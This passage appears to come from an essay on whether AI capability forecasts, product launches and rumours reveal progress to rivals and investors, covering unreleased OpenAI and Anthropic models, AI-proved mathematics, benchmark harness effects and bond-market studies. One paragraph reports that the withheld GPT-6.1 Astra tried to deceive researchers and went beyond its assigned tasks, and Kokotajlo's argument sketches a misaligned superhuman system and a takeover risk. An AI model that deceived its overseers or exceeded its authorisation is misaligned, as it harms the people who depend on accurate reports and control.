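Anthropic said that every capability it could measure had so far followed the same kind of curve, and that it had not yet seen the curve bend. Outsiders could not have known this. An engineer at another company who wondered whether progress was about to stall would have learned something from it, though not how to keep progress going. Anthropic acknowledged that the curve might flatten because of limits in chips or energy, or because good research judgement cannot come from scaling alone, but it thought this unlikely.

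Anthropic has two different reasons to publish alarming forecasts. They support its argument, made in the same essay, that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, and they make its products look impressive. Either reason could lead the company to publish the same forecast, so the forecast deserves less weight than it would from somebody with nothing to gain.

Suppose a company would predict a breakthrough 90% of the time if its private results were very promising, and 60% of the time if they weren't. Its prediction is then only 1.5 times as likely in the first case as in the second, so it would raise someone's belief that the results are very promising from 40% to 50%. A disinterested forecaster whose prediction was 3 times as likely in the first case would raise that belief further, even though the company knows much more.

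Some well-informed people have remained unconvinced by such predictions. Anthropic had forecast powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. The post gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but called for more precision, with intermediate milestones that people could check. Even if Anthropic's prediction had tripled such a reader's odds, it would only have raised their estimate from about 2% to 6%.

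OpenAI set an intermediate milestone. The Information reported in 2025 that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI systems to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

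Meeting the first date should make the second more credible, but how much more depends on who measures the result. Suppose OpenAI would announce success 95% of the time if it had really succeeded, and 50% of the time if the result was doubtful. Its announcement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If an independent evaluator would also confirm a real success 95% of the time, but a doubtful one only 5% of the time, the confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of 19. A reader who starts out 40% confident that OpenAI succeeded would be 56% confident after the announcement alone, or 93% confident after the confirmation alone. These numbers are illustrative, and a reader who trusts OpenAI more would use a figure lower than 50%.

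The first milestone also leaves out much of what makes the second difficult. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher planned for March 2028 would set its own research questions, whereas people give the intern its tasks. Fortune also reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. This shows that researchers found the agents useful, but not that the agents could decide what to investigate.

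Anthropic's internal tests suggest that this gap is real. The company looked at 129 moments in research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, and in April 2026 its best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, where the person's choice was already strong, the models proposed a better one only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged both sets. So a competitor who believes that AI can do an intern's work could still reasonably doubt the March 2028 date.

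### When a prediction is really a report

Some statements about the future are partly reports of what has already happened. "We expect an automated researcher by March 2028" is a forecast and a declaration of intent. "We have an automated research intern" reports a demonstration, even though outsiders cannot see it. OpenAI's further remark that it was making "strong progress" towards the researcher falls between the two, because OpenAI implies that it has encouraging results but doesn't say what they are.

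Anthropic's essay also combines a forecast with a demonstration. It predicts week-long tasks for 2027 and reports that teams of Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap in an AI safety experiment, compared with roughly 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. The agents spent 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, a rival who had doubted that AI could run such a project learned from the result, and would have learned the same thing without the predictions.

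The more specific a company's forecast is, and the nearer its date, the more likely it is to describe a result the company already has. A developer that promises a precise score on a difficult test next month has probably already trained the model and seen its score. It is very unlikely to have done so for a system due in 18 months. Competitors can often infer this, so a company can reveal a result even when it presents it as a forecast.

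A claimed result from inside a company is still weaker evidence than a product, because outsiders cannot repeat it. Scientists who doubted the cold fusion announcement could try the experiment in their laboratories, and their failures discredited the claim. A rival that doubts what OpenAI or Anthropic has reported about an internal system can try to build something similar, but if it fails, it will not know whether the claim was false or its own method was not good enough.

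## Whether released products show the most that AI can do

In 2026, released products did not show the most that AI could do, because companies had better systems in their laboratories and users had not yet learned how to get the best out of the released ones. Products do, however, convince outsiders more than companies' claims do.

### Models the public could not use

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was well known before it went on sale. In the last week of July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demonstrated it to policymakers and regulators in Washington. 机器之心's *刚刚，OpenAI全新模型Astra曝光* (2026), citing The Information's unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI had emphasised Astra's ability to run several agents together for a long time on difficult problems, though readers had no way to check this.

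Firmer evidence came on 1 August, when OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which gave results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. OpenAI credited the results to an internal version of Astra. Mathematicians could check the proofs, some with the help of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. But they could not tell how often Astra had failed, because OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without finding a solution, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew how far Astra was ahead of existing models in mathematics.

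On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the release began two days later, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so someone who judged Astra's cyber abilities only by using the product would have underestimated them, while OpenAI's announcement gave a more accurate picture.

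Anthropic was similarly careful with Claude Mythos Preview and gave only limited access to it. METR added an early version to its public chart in May and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more. In late July, as Willison mentions, Anthropic reported that it had spent $100,000 using the model to find weaknesses in cryptography. Cryptographers can examine a weakness once it has been described, but they need access to the model to test how easily it would find another.

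Outsiders know much less about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI never released it, so the public could not test its reported improvements or faults. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help, but had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done.

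GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Anyone can learn about that ability from the rating, including a customer who might never notice it while using the model for spreadsheets.

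### Mathematics from an unreleased model

On 8 September, five days after launching Astra, OpenAI announced a proof by an internal model that it described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an argument that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, which would settle one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A competitor using Astra that week to gauge OpenAI's progress would have been testing a weaker model than the best OpenAI had.

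On 6 October, OpenAI then released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, which it did not name, and published the results it considered significant. If each family answered one problem, the model produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. This figure is rough because one family might cover several problems and OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results. Still, outsiders in August had not known how many problems OpenAI had tried.

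Checking began immediately, and the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Mathematicians had to check the rest by reading the arguments.

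Even a correct proof does not show how the model found it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advised treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. OpenAI also said that the computing used was equivalent, on average, to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions to the usual procedure, including a paper on the Riemann zeta function that a person had edited for readability.

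A rival laboratory probably cares more about the prompts and the cost than about the theorems. If the claims are true, a model can do original research cheaply and with almost no help, which gives the rival reason to aim for the same result. The rival would learn much less from the 722 manuscripts if OpenAI's staff guided the work without disclosing it.

Lean has limits too. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof did not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thought the code probably contained a different solution, and OpenAI said its models might have come up with two proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, which describes this episode, also reports that OpenAI claimed on 26 October that a model had proved the existence part of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills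 theory used in particle physics. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it.

On 10 November the physicists declared themselves satisfied. They published about a million lines of Lean code but still withheld the written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory, which OpenAI had not done. So outsiders could disagree about what the model had achieved even after a computer had checked every line.

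Woit also noted that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it and publishing them. OpenAI gained little time by keeping the written proof private.

By contrast, independent mathematicians could verify Anthropic's most famous result without the company's help. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, a group of mathematicians had run it through several independent checking programs by the following day. But the proof was the joint work of an expert and a model, so they could not tell how much of it Claude would have managed alone.

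### How a rumour started a project

OpenAI began work on its Navier–Stokes proof after hearing of somebody else's success. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on the problem for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It then set its internal model to work on all the open ones, and the agents reached a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started.

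The rumour was a demonstration hazard that involved no product, paper or forecast. By OpenAI's account, it learned from the rumour only that the problem might now be within reach, not how to solve it. OpenAI said it also tried the problem because its model had recently improved. This account may be incomplete. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions, which contained all his drafts. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but he says he got no answer about training.

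The episode suggests that companies sometimes learn what is feasible from gossip well before a launch. It is a small example, though, because OpenAI already had a model that could do the work and only had to apply it to a new problem for a few days. Building a better model takes far longer, and a rumour would have to be much more convincing to justify the expense.

### What is left for forecasters to infer

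In nearly all these cases, the public first learned of the capability from a developer or from a journalist with inside sources. Forecasters had expected AI to get better at mathematics, but OpenAI itself revealed that it had a model well ahead of Astra. For anyone worried in September 2026 about giving competitors ideas, that announcement was a greater cause for concern than the forecasts were.

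Governments also disclose AI capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems. According to the report, in 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete cyber tasks that usually require a person with over ten years' experience. The institute does not publish the details of its high-risk tests, and it warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast. A competitor could learn from the report that the ability existed, but very little about how to produce it.

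Forecasters still have two things to estimate that nobody has disclosed: how far the best internal models are ahead of the public ones, and how fast that lead is changing. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. OpenAI's public models have gained about one point a month on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. If their internal models improve at the same rate, the undisclosed lead is

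1 point a month × 3 to 9 months = 3 to 9 points.

The top of that range is slightly more than the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If internal progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the lead becomes roughly 6 to 17 points. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines figures from different companies and assumes that the delay has not changed. But it shows why two people who have used the same products can reasonably disagree about where AI stands today.

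The delay is also hard to estimate. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three days after the agents finished it, much sooner than Kokotajlo's range suggests. The model that produced the proof must have existed for longer than that, but OpenAI had not said how long. A company may publish its successes within days and still take months to reveal what else the same model can do.

A frontier developer can make a fair guess about its rivals' unreleased models from its own experience. If its best internal model is four months ahead of its products, it will probably assume a similar gap at other companies. An investor or a government without a laboratory lacks that experience, so it learns more from an estimate of hidden progress.

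### Abilities that users have not found

A released model can also do things that its users, and sometimes its makers, have not yet got it to do. Christiano's example was chain-of-thought prompting, which several people discovered independently within two months of GPT-3's release. By his account, OpenAI's staff had discussed the idea before they trained the model. The method did not spread widely at first, which he attributed to limited access to GPT-3 and to the method not working very well yet.

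Both sides of the dispute can cite this example. The people who found the ability needed no forecast, but most people who had heard of GPT-3 did not know about the ability and would have underestimated the product if they had judged it by what it usually did.

A test from 2026 shows how large the difference can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the state of the game and controls what it can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense a long history.

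| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its best result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had found out in July why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was so bad at the ARC-AGI-3 games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every time. Once the record of moves grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest ones. When OpenAI turned on the two settings it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from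 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but ARC Prize now reports both sets and uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. The higher score is probably more relevant to a competitor who wants to know what OpenAI's customers can do.

People who compare scores from different harnesses can badly misread the rate of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness, and acknowledged that TNW's own coverage had done the same. On that comparison, Astra gained 92 points. With the Standard harness for both models, it gained 55. About 40% of the apparent jump therefore came from the change of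 software, and a trend line through the two published figures would have been much too steep. Someone who took Sol's 7.8% as a full measure of its ability would have thought OpenAI was further behind than it was.

Better software has helped in practical work too. On SWE-bench, the test of real programming problems, the UK AI Security Institute compared models running with only basic software to the best agents that outside developers had built from models. In late 2024 the added software raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, the newest model with basic software did not match the best agent from the previous generation. An engineer who tried a new model on launch day might have thought that progress had stalled, because nobody had yet built good software for it. The difference had shrunk in the institute's latest tests, but the institute could not tell whether the added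 software now mattered less or the test had become too easy.

The institute accepts that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the tester has not found the right way to use it, and a competitor often cannot tell which without trying several approaches.

Forecasters have less to reveal about this second gap than about the first. Anyone with access to a released model can experiment with it today, and a prediction that somebody will find a better method by next year does not help them much in finding it. Practical advice can help immediately. In its article on the two settings, OpenAI told every developer who used its models how to get more out of them, without making any claim about the future.

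### Whether companies should train advanced AI in secret

Some people who worry about fast progress still want companies to reveal more of what their internal models can do. Kokotajlo argued for this in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defined AGI as a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He expected the company that built it to keep it secret for months, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, government intervention and competitors trying harder to catch up. Meanwhile, they would use the system to build more powerful ones.

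Secrecy would leave perhaps a few dozen people to work out whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the system's makers would most likely end up wrongly trusting a superhuman system with goals they had not intended. Even if they controlled it, they would have enough power to be tempted to take over the government.

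He had once held the opposite view, thinking that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but he came to believe that they would race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expected China's government to find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

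So he proposed that companies should publish the best scores of their internal models once those models passed certain benchmarks. They should also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model they were using internally, and explain publicly why they thought it was safe. They would not release the model's parameters or code. He accepted that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thought the benefit of having ten to a thousand times as much brainpower on the safety work outweighed this.

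In the discussion below the essay, one reader doubted that the downside would be small. The reader argued that American companies do not spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project, so they and the developers of open models could learn a great deal from such disclosures. They would learn from the results which research direction worked, and could more easily persuade investors to fund very large projects. They could also train their own models on the disclosed models' outputs.

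Another participant agreed that these were good reasons for a company not to disclose on its own, but thought that if a rule made the whole industry disclose, the closer race would do little harm unless a leading company spends more on safety when its American rivals are further behind. This participant also suspected that investors and people in the industry already knew roughly what was happening inside the companies. The public and most officials did not, and without a credible source they could dismiss it all as hype.

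The reader who raised the objection sympathized with the point about safety spending but added further complications. Sharing might speed up the whole field, or slow it by making secret methods less worth paying for. It might also be better for information to flow from reckless companies to careful ones than the other way, and a general rule could not ensure that.

The Navier–Stokes rumour is some evidence against Kokotajlo's claim that rivals are already doing all they can. OpenAI had a suitable model but did not try it on the prize problems until it heard that somebody else had succeeded. His argument fits spending on chips and training better than it fits the choice of research problems. Companies were already close to the limit of what they could get for chips and training, but a company can choose among many research problems, and news of a success can change which one it tries next.

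Kokotajlo's proposals also differ in their risks. A benchmark score shows rivals that something is feasible without showing them how, whereas access to the model would let outsiders test the company's claims but might also let a competitor copy some of the model's abilities. Monitoring could reduce that risk, particularly if each researcher's use were limited. OpenAI did roughly the reverse of what Kokotajlo wanted when it published its mathematics without the model. Competitors and investors could see that it had a powerful system, but independent researchers could not examine the system for dangerous behaviour.

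## What followed launches and what followed forecasts

Companies rarely explain why they started a project when they did, so evidence of what launches and forecasts have caused is usually indirect. Some of it comes from people who built rivals to OpenAI's GPT-3. Much of the rest comes from financial markets, where investors react within days and leave a public record.

### GPT-3 and the models that came after it

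In a 2022 project for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier studied how other organisations had come to build models like GPT-3. To judge how surprising GPT-3 had been, he combined three estimates of when people in the field would otherwise have expected such a model:

| Method | Expected date | Months after GPT-3's publication | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the average trend in training compute would reach GPT-3's level | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
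| When the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's level | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| A researcher's remark that GPT-3 pushed other laboratories about a year ahead | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The first method follows the average model, although GPT-3 was unusually expensive, and Cottier thought the date it gave was probably too late. The second allows for the fact that some models used about ten times as much compute as the trend predicted. The weighted average is

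0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months,

with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. Cottier said the interval should probably be wider, because the first two estimates use the same data. The average also owes a lot to the method he thought was biased. Without it, the other two would give about five months.

A model's early arrival does not necessarily speed up other developers' work. Cottier's best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He judged this figure from correspondence and other evidence rather than calculating it. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind trained its own large model, Gopher, in November and December 2020.

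Cottier could not tell whether the push came from insider knowledge, the published paper or the publicity that followed. He thought GPT-3 had probably finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper. People at leading developers agreed with him that information sometimes leaked between companies. If DeepMind's managers already knew about GPT-3, the paper deserves less credit for those six months.

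Public interest surged only after people began showing on Twitter what they could do with the model. OpenAI had tried to avoid hype in the paper, which may partly explain the delay, but the timing fits the view that people are more easily convinced by something they can see working.

A forecast of sorts was available even earlier, in January 2020, when OpenAI published measurements showing that language models improved predictably as developers made them larger. Anyone could have extended the trend. But the researcher behind Cottier's third estimate recalled that while several groups were training ever larger models, "it wasn't obviously clear to everyone that scale was the main ingredient". GPT-3 seems to have persuaded people who were not persuaded by the trend.

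Many of the people GPT-3 persuaded still could not build a similar model. Cottier considered access to compute the largest obstacle, and engineering expertise the second largest. EleutherAI, an independent collective, received free computing from the cloud company CoreWeave, but its finished model had only 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Sid Black, one of its main contributors, estimated a roughly 40–50% chance that the group could have reproduced GPT-3 with more chips. GPT-3 therefore probably sped up mainly the companies that already had the money and staff, which are also the companies most likely to build the next frontier model.

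### Bond yields around launches

Investors can react to a launch even if they could not build a model. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines whether US government bonds reacted to launches. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

They chose bonds because a share price mixes beliefs about one company's profits with beliefs about the whole economy. A government bond mainly reflects the second kind. If *M* is the value investors place today on one unit of consumption *h* years from now, the yearly yield on a safe bond that makes a single payment after *h* years is

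yield = E[*M*]^(−1/*h*) − 1,

where E means the average over everything that might happen. People who expect to be much richer care less about an extra dollar in the future, so *M* falls and yields rise. Yields should also rise if people think AI may kill them, because they have less reason to save.

Andrews and Farboodi found instead that yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks after the release. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a 30-year bond with a single payment by roughly 3%.

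More than half of the releases came in 2025, so the days after one release often overlapped with the days before the next. To separate the releases, Andrews and Farboodi estimated an average change in yields for each day before and after a release, counting a calendar day towards every release near it. They then added up the daily changes across the window.

Thirty releases is a small sample, and a lot of other news moved bonds in those years, so the researchers checked in two ways whether chance could explain the result. First, they ran a permutation test, drawing 5,000 sets of random dates with the same number in each year and counting how often these produced changes as large as the real dates did. Second, they kept the release dates fixed and shifted the yield record backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another,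 but it meant dropping the releases after early July 2025.

They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. One of its questions asks when a general AI system will first appear, and requires the system to pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. Around 17 releases the median date moved earlier, and around the other 13 it moved later. The table gives the p-values, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested:

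| Test and window | All 30 releases | 17 with an earlier forecast | 13 with a later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates, 15 trading days either side | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Random dates, 30 days either side | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Shifted yields, 15 days either side | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Shifted yields, 30 days either side | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and the 17 releases that forecasters took as good news about the pace of AI, and weak elsewhere. A third test found a similar pattern. Releases that moved the forecast towards earlier dates tended to come with larger falls in yields over the shorter window (corrected p-value 0.003), but the relationship was not significant over the longer one (0.441).

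If investors had already learned from earlier forecasts everything a launch would reveal, yields should not have moved in any consistent direction when the models came out. Metaculus forecasters also changed their minds around launches, so they were probably learning from the same products. This supports the claim that people learn something from launches that they had not learned from forecasts.

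Andrews and Farboodi's results also give some support to the view that forecasts can reveal something new. Bonds moved most when expected dates for general AI moved, which suggests that investors care about those dates. A forecast they trusted might affect them similarly, even without a new product. Andrews and Farboodi did not test this, because they used the Metaculus forecasts only to sort releases.

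Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Information may have leaked, since outside testers had early access to some of the models, but something unrelated to the releases could also have caused the early fall. Andrews and Farboodi addressed some alternative explanations by controlling for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. They also repeated the random-date test with dates drawn from central bank meetings, technology conferences and official data releases. The falls around the 17 model releases remained significant for long-term bonds.

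Investors' conclusions are harder to determine. In the simplest model Andrews and Farboodi considered, each release lowered either investors' expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, those reductions would total about 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi called these figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

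They left several other explanations open. AI might enrich people who save most of what they earn, and their savings would push yields down. It might also make the savers who hold government bonds poorer while the economy as a whole grows. Or faster growth might make US government debt safer, though the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

The S&P 500 and the shares of the chip designer Nvidia mostly moved no differently around these releases than around random dates. If launches had regularly convinced investors to put much more money into AI, Nvidia's shares should have been among the first to rise.

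### Open models moved yields the other way

All the models in that sample came from companies that keep their flagship models closed. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models from developers such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, for a total of 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025. He confirmed the fall after closed releases, with 30-year yields 13 to 18 basis points lower 15 trading days later, but found that yields were 11 to 15 points higher after open releases. The difference between the two was highly significant, though the rise after open releases was less certain on its own, with p-values of 0.04 to 0.08. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero.

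Open and closed language models use much the same technology, so investors can hardly have been responding only to news of what AI can do. They may also have been considering who would profit from it. Björkegren suggested, for example, that open models lead more companies to borrow and invest in their own AI, which would raise interest rates. He also acknowledged that open and closed models might have been released at different times for unrelated reasons.

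Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Both results can be right. If good news about a closed model lowers yields and good news about an open one raises them, comparing good news with bad in a mixed sample will show little difference. When Björkegren looked at closed and open models separately, his estimates pointed slightly in that direction but were extremely imprecise.

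His result makes the bond evidence less useful for judging what launches reveal. Open models usually trail the best closed ones, so they rarely prove that something new is feasible, yet their launches moved yields by about as much as those of closed models.

### Shares and the use of AI

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, instead compared companies with one another. They built a weekly measure of growth in AI use from records of 380 trillion tokens that customers had processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write. They then ranked companies by how closely their shares had moved with this measure.

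Over the five days around a release by a frontier developer, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. Other developers' releases had smaller effects. Borri and colleagues describe an earlier study that found a gap of about 5% after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, which was a much bigger surprise than later releases.

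But the most exposed companies also did better in weeks without a frontier release. Their advantage was 0.60% a week across the whole period and still 0.34% without the release weeks. Investors seem to have learned about AI's value between launches too, perhaps by watching customers use it more. They may also have read forecasts, but Borri and colleagues did not try to measure that. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's use of language models, and developers and other sophisticated users are overrepresented on it.

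### The week before markets noticed DeepSeek

Even a working product sometimes needs somebody to draw attention to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that specialists noticed at once, but public attention peaked a week later, on 27 January. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store, and technology shares had fallen sharply. There had been a similar delay with GPT-3.

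Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, puts most of the market reaction between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model had circulated. He compares it with the reaction to Kimi K3, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released on 16 July 2026:

| Change in price | Around DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Around Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
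|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of semiconductor companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese AI developer | No data | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by similar amounts after the two launches, but different companies lost. Both models were close to the best of their time, so capability alone does not easily explain the difference. Taboga attributes it to price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. It also reported that training R1's base model had cost about $5.6 million, compared with a common estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Kimi K3 cost $15 for a million tokens of output, so it looked more like another competitor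 at the existing price. That was worst for small companies that sold similar models and little else.

DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in December 2024. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and later analyses questioned it. Investors were therefore reacting partly to an unverified claim that had been public for about a month. The launch drew people's attention to that claim, which is closer to an attention hazard than to a demonstration hazard.

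Their conclusion about chips also turned out to be wrong, at least over the following year. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Weekly use of models on OpenRouter grew from about 0.5 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Lower prices seem to have led people to use much more AI. A study that treated the fall in Nvidia's shares as a sign of lower chip purchases would have got the direction wrong.

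Taboga also describes what developers did after R1, which is more relevant here. OpenAI released open-weight reasoning models, and Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax released strong open models. OpenAI had kept its main language models closed since GPT-3, so its decision looks like a response to competition. But Alibaba had been publishing open models before R1, and model development takes months, so the order of events does not show that R1 caused the later releases.

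Taboga did not adjust the market figures for other news. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing semiconductor shares while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. He uses the figures to describe what happened and makes no claim about cause.

### A market fall after a piece of fiction

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents have replaced large numbers of software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Unemployment has reached 10.2%, the S&P 500 has fallen 38%, and well-paid borrowers can no longer repay their mortgages.

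The essay reported no new AI capability. Its preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". On the Monday, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by more than 800 points, or 1.66%, and software shares did especially badly (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The week the AI scare turned real*). Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

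Investors were also reacting to news about US tariffs, so nobody can say how much of the 1.66% drop was due to the essay. Software companies are less exposed to tariffs than manufacturers, so their larger losses are some evidence that worry about AI contributed. But investors were already nervous about AI and software before Citrini published the essay.

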